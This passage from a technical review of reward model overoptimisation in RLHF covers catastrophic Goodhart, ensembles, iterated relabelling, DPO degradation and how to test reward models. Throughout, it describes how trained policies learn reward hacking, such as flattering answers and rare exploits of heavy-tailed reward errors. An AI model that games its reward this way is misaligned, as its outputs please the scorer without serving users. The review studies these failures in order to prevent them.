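The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate log M from √(log M). The difference between the two is not statistically significant in the first three rows of the table, and with noisy labels log M fits the smallest model slightly better. The choice matters for extrapolation. Under √(log M), going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would bring 85% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000. Under log M, it would bring 111% as much.

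Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The gain itself can grow by a different percentage because each fitted formula also includes a constant.

The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than the explanation for it. Each response appeared in only one training pair, so in the theory a policy could do no better than pick a response that won its comparison, for an expected gain of about 0.56s regardless of M. The measured gain probably kept growing because the reward model generalised across texts, which the theory leaves out by assuming independent rewards. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, from two at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

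The researchers did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so their results do not reflect the instabilities of PPO. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### When a KL penalty cannot prevent failure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the distribution of extreme errors determines whether a KL penalty can work. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows.

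Suppose that, with probability 10/t, a policy produces a response whose learned reward is too high by more than some large t. These responses alone add at least 10 to its average learned reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when such errors have probability t⁻³ under the reference model, which is heavy-tailed, and when they have probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's instead of taking its logarithm.

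| t | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10 | 100 million |

With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a policy can reach any learned reward with almost no KL penalty, whatever the KL weight. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous learned reward. Its true reward hardly changes if the true reward has light tails. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

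They prove a more favourable result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, lowering the KL weight enough makes the optimal policy's true reward as high as desired. The result requires independence, as the moon-landing example shows. The learned reward there never exceeds 5, but the KL-regularised policy still ends up with flattery because the error falls on one poor answer.

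Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately Gaussian. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also approximately Gaussian, but the larger model's result was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.4 units of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

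This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, although light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A real reward model also has a finite highest score, so the theorem applies only approximately. Kwa and colleagues say that training might not find the catastrophic policies even if they exist, and that a bounded reward, such as the centred sigmoid of Fu and colleagues, rules them out. But Kwa and colleagues consider independence unlikely in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

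The table also suggests that a different divergence could help. With a chi-squared penalty, the same manoeuvre incurs a larger penalty as t grows. In general, the policy can raise its average error by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the error, so the penalty rules out catastrophic Goodhart whenever that variance is finite. However, the penalty is just as large for making a rare but excellent answer common, and it does not identify which rare answers are excellent.

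### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. Suppose three models score the flattering answer 5, 1 and 0, and all score the white suits 1. The flattering answer has the higher mean score, 2 against 1, but ranking answers by their lowest score puts the white suits first, 1 against 0. Using the lowest score is a simple form of pessimism, the approach that Zhu and colleagues justify for linear rewards.

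Ensembles cannot detect an error that all their members share. If all three models gave the flattery 5, the minimum would also be 5. Shared errors are likely when the members have the same training data or pretrained backbone. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues had proposed combining ensembles with conservative optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the improvement from averaging the scores as limited. Running several reward models also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Averaging the models' parameters into one network avoids the extra computation but removes the disagreement that a pessimistic method would use.

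Too much pessimism about the reward can make a policy worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways to prepare for errors in the reward. Standard distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst plausible case. The paper's alternative chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in reward between a policy and the best policy for the same case.

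The standard and regret methods differ even with just two answers, A and B, with learned rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose both rewards could be off, by errors whose sizes add up to at most δ. When δ = 2, the standard method gives each answer half the time, ignoring which one scored higher, while the regret method gives A 75% of the time. The regret method always gives A when δ is 1 or less, and approaches an even split as δ grows.

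Wang and colleagues apply this rule in training by adding a bonus to a GRPO-style algorithm for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. In their experiments, peak gold reward on held-out data was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard robust optimisation. These results support their case against excessive pessimism, but peak gold reward does not measure how quickly each method deteriorates afterwards.

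The regret method gives little protection against one large error. When the three moon-landing answers have learned rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and δ = 5, which is just enough to allow for the error, the regret method still gives the flattering answer 90% of the time. Standard robust optimisation gives it 50% of the time. A developer who expects a few severe errors may therefore prefer standard robust optimisation, which is more pessimistic, despite its lower peak in the experiment.

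### New labels between rounds

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses attacks the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds share a total distance d equally, the gain becomes

d · ( a − b · log d + b · log k ).

Relabelling over k rounds adds b · d · log k to the gain, where d is the total distance. At a fixed d, going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, while going from three to four adds only 0.29 · b · d. If the developer also trains further as k increases, the formula implies that the peak gain rises in proportion to k without limit, but Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down when each round covers too short a distance.

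Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of annotators. They ran four rounds, each with new labels for 1,000 instructions, and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. The reward models became more robust and gold reward rose, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

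The benefit depended heavily on what the researchers carried over between rounds. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked far better than the alternatives, though it takes more computation every round. A reward model trained only on labels for the latest policy's responses might lack evidence about older mistakes, which the policy could then repeat. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was also robust, but it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

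These models are very small by current standards. The gold model also gives perfectly consistent labels, whereas human annotators would make errors, some of which could recur in every round.

### Direct methods

Policies trained with methods such as DPO can get worse with more optimisation, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with one that becomes zero once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. They tried seven KL weights for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

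With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other methods and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is only weak evidence of a shared cause.

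Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in those with a tighter KL constraint. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

Developers also cannot rely on training statistics to decide when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. A fall in the probability of preferred responses was not a reliable warning either, because win rates at first improved as it fell and declined only later.

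Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that nobody compared, because the training loss does not determine their probabilities. They reproduced the effect in a small artificial task, where a network chose one of three actions at each step. They used a single preference pair, first training the network on the preferred sequence with supervised learning and then applying each direct method to the pair. All three methods moved substantial probability from the two sequences in the pair to sequences that were not in the data.

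## How to tell whether a reward model is good enough to train on

Scoring a test set is much cheaper than training a policy, so developers usually choose reward models by their pairwise accuracy. For a given prompt, this is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order:

accuracy = P( sign( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) = sign( r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′) ) )

where the pair comes from some chosen distribution. Guessing gives 50%. Nobody observes r⋆, so benchmarks use labels from people or other models instead, and wrong labels limit how high a score can go. If 80% of labels are right and the errors are random, a perfect reward model agrees with 80% of them, and one that orders 90% of pairs correctly agrees with 74%.

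### What benchmarks measure

RewardBench is still a common reference, and some researchers now use its successor, RewardBench 2. High scores are no longer rare. For example, the Llama-based model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues averages 85.8.

A single accuracy figure can hide a reward model's weaknesses on particular qualities. Huo and colleagues therefore turned their tests of reward models' internal vectors into a benchmark, MRMBench, which reports six qualities separately. On its easier version, the best average was 79.6%, from a General Preference Model built on Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, reached 75.2%. On a harder version with three labels per quality, the same General Preference Model averaged 67.0% but scored only 51.5% on correctness. Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench results correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with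 PPO.

Studies disagree about how well ordinary accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality. Frick and colleagues (2024) compared several benchmark measures with the results of RLHF. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, say that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor in that study. Raychev and colleagues cite the same study, along with one by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that accuracy can predict poorly. Both readings could be right, since the best of several measures may still predict poorly.

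### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Benchmark pairs are usually off-policy, meaning the policy being trained did not write them, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only that policy's responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much this difference matters. They treated ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the true reward and used it to label pairs of responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For some prompts, the response pair came from the policy they were about to train, and for the rest it came from the dataset.

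| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark made from the dataset's responses would rank the last model first, although that model is the worst at ordering the policy's responses. Samples from one policy probably resemble one another more than answers from several different models do, so ordering them requires detecting smaller differences. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking.

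### Why the spread of scores matters

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses does not guarantee fast training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which for one prompt is

Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.61. If the rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the order would be the same, but the variance would be only 0.000061.

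The policy gradient is small when the reward model's scores barely vary across the policy's responses. The gradient is E[ r · ∇log π ], and ∇log π averages to zero over those responses, so the gradient equals the covariance between the reward and ∇log π. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

A gradient that is small at first could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. Let v be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by γ. Then

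t ≥ C / v^(1/3), with C = min{ 1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β)) } / (8L²J²).

Here L is the maximum response length, β is the KL weight, and J is the largest effect the parameters have on the policy's logits during that time. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, because the policy hardly changes. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and training that follows the exact gradient, not a sampled estimate, in infinitely small steps.

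The bound becomes ten times larger when the variance is a thousand times smaller, but it is too loose to predict the length of a real run. With 512 tokens, γ = 0.1, v = 0.001 and J = 1, the bound is only about half a step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The theorem explains why low variance slows training, but experiments are needed to measure the slowdown.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one. They further assume that each response has its own parameter, as in a table, and that the KL weight is small. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers. One reward model orders them all correctly, but its scores fall within a range of width 1/T. Another gives a single good answer a score of 1 and gives the other 99 scores close to zero, in exactly the reverse of their correct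 order. It orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. With the accurate model, the time needed for a given gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to T, so it has no upper limit as T increases. With the inaccurate model, the time is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good answer's starting probability.

The inaccurate model works here because it ranks the good answer first and its errors are all among answers that training makes rarer. If it gave its top score to a bad answer, training would quickly lower the true reward. The theorem shows that accuracy over all pairs is an incomplete test, but it does not show that accurate reward models are bad to train on.

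### Testing the theory

To separate accuracy from variance, Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model to their five. It used the true reward but multiplied the scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. They trained the policy with RLOO against each model. The table shows how the models' properties correlated with the rise in reward after one pass over the prompts.

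| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in learned reward | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The correlations appear to be calculated from only these six models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so comparing those models cannot show which of the two matters. The experiment does confirm that a policy improves slowly when trained on the flattened model, despite that model's perfect accuracy.

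Razin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses before measuring reward variance. A reward variance of 0.63, the highest among the trained models, therefore means that about 63% of the variation in scores was between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, the figure was 26%. The rest of the variation came from differences in average score between prompts, which policy training does not use.

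This may partly explain the surprising result that training on a learned reward at first raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. When a reward's level varies greatly between prompts, rescaling by the total spread shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt. However, the link between variance and speed persisted in a further test, which used a smaller policy and reward models that all had the same average variance within prompts.

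Accuracy mattered more as training continued. When policies were trained on the learned rewards, their true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the rest, its variance is 0.16 for a policy that gives that answer 20% of the time, but only about 0.0001 for a policy that gives it once in 10,000 attempts. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, on several starting policies. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest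 rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

### Whether rescaling solves the problem

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, such rescaling did not change the results.

When a reward model orders responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, GRPO is a better remedy because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the scores. The reward model would then train a policy in almost the same way as the true reward.

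But GRPO cannot help much when the variance is low because good responses are rare. If the policy gives the rewarded answer once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight samples contains it about 0.08% of the time. In all the other groups every score is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the reward. When the answer does appear, its advantage is about 2.6 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. Dividing by the standard deviation over all the policy's responses, which is 0.01, would multiply the update by 100. Razin and colleagues repeated their comparison of public reward models, this time training with GRPO, and report that the theory's implications still hold.

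### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues found a gap between accuracy and training value in generative reward models. They trained reasoning judges and answer-only judges, which give just the verdict, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, measured by agreement with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge.

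The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO and had the reference judge compare the policies' stories. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The ratings depend on which policies are compared, so the researchers also rated all eight matched settings together. The table shows the gap between the answer-only policy's peak and the reasoning policy's lower peak, and the win rate it implies.

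| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Gap in peak Elo (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

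The answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. The intervals reflect only the choice of comparisons, not variation between training runs, because each setting has one run per type of judge.

More training on the labels could also make the same judge less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy.

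One possible explanation is that accuracy measures how often a reward model errs, but not on which pairs. Suppose two reward models are both right on 90% of the response pairs sampled from a policy. The first errs at random, while the second errs only when exactly one of the two responses is flattering, and then always scores that response higher. At first, about 5% of responses are flattering, so about 10% of pairs contain exactly one. Training with the second model makes flattery more common. Once 30% of responses are flattering, 42% of pairs contain exactly one, and the model's accuracy has fallen to 58%. Training with the first model makes flattery rarer, because it still scores the better response higher in nine out of ten such pairs.

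Raychev and colleagues make a similar point about the DPO gradient. Reversing a label changes the gradient by β · ∇Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios, so some labeling mistakes move the policy more than others. Judges also affect which pairs the policy trains on, because the training program discards pairs with conflicting verdicts. The researchers did not measure how much either effect contributed.

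The result does not show that reasoning makes judges worse for training policies, because the difference could come from how the judges were trained. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges with supervised learning. The reference judge is also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). A policy could also earn high ratings with repetitive writing. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories had the same opening line.

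### Forecasting the effect of a change

Developers often edit a reward model, for example to make it favour long answers less, and usually learn whether the edit worked only after a training run. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the result from samples of the current policy. Their method extends the rule that optimisation changes the true reward at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. The same rule holds for any measurable feature f of a response, such as its number of headers. If an edit changes the reward by Δr, its effect on the average of f is approximately

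κ · E[ Cov( f, Δr ) ]

where the covariance is taken within each prompt and κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Suppose the policy's four answers to a prompt have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headers, and the edit raises their scores by 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.35, so the policy should write more headers than it would have without the edit.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They made eight reward models that gave higher or lower rewards for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a control without these changes. They fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs from six starting policies. Under a rule also set in advance, they excluded two of the changed reward models from the main analysis because response length grew uncontrollably. For the other six, the forecast direction was the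 same across starting policies in 20 cases, and it was correct in all 20. The forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps.

Another forecast, based on the average drop in score when a feature is deleted from a response, explained only 50% of the change, mainly because it missed changes in length. The covariance method also worked when the researchers replaced the reward model with each of three others trained on more data. With κ taken from the earlier runs, it explained 66% of the change.

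Forecasts of quality did not hold up as long. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the learned reward and a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. The forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on this gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by step 200. Under GRPO, the correlation went from 0.89 to −0.83, so differences in reward scale do not explain the reversal. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking at step 25 had also largely reversed by step 200. The ranking of the three replacement reward models stayed the same throughout.

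The reversal seems to come from how far the policy moves. Policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that lowered the value of headers. In a later experiment with a similar edit, Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps and found that it had doubled at one KL weight and changed sign at another. They recommend repeating the calculation during training. The method can flag unwanted side effects before a long run, but so far it has been tested on only one small policy, with other reward models used in place of human judgement.

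### Checks before and during training

A developer can start by sampling several responses from the current policy to each of a few hundred training prompts and asking people to compare pairs of them. With 500 comparisons, a reward model's accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the best of Razin and colleagues' five models from the worst, but not from the next best. If two people label some of the same pairs, how often they agree indicates roughly how accurate a reward model could be.

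The same samples show how much scores vary within each prompt. The developer can count the prompts whose responses all score nearly the same, then read some of those responses to see whether they are equally good. If they are, the reward model is right and the policy has little to learn from that prompt. Otherwise, the reward model is missing differences in quality.

Testing a reward model on random pairs of answers can miss a rare but serious error. If a policy gives an overrated, flattering answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such answer, so a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and still be 98% accurate. Best-of-n sampling finds this kind of error without any training. A set of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one flattering answer, which will be selected if it scores highest. People can compare the top-scoring answers with ordinary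 samples, and if they don't prefer the top-scoring answers, the reward model is not ready for strong optimisation.

During training, people also need to compare the policy's responses with those of the starting policy at several KL divergences. Small improvements take many comparisons to detect. If the true win rate is 55%, a standard test needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. A learned judge can make more comparisons for less money, but it should come from a different model family than the reward model, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. The accuracy and spread measured at the start apply only to the starting policy, so the developer has to measure both again as the policy's responses change.
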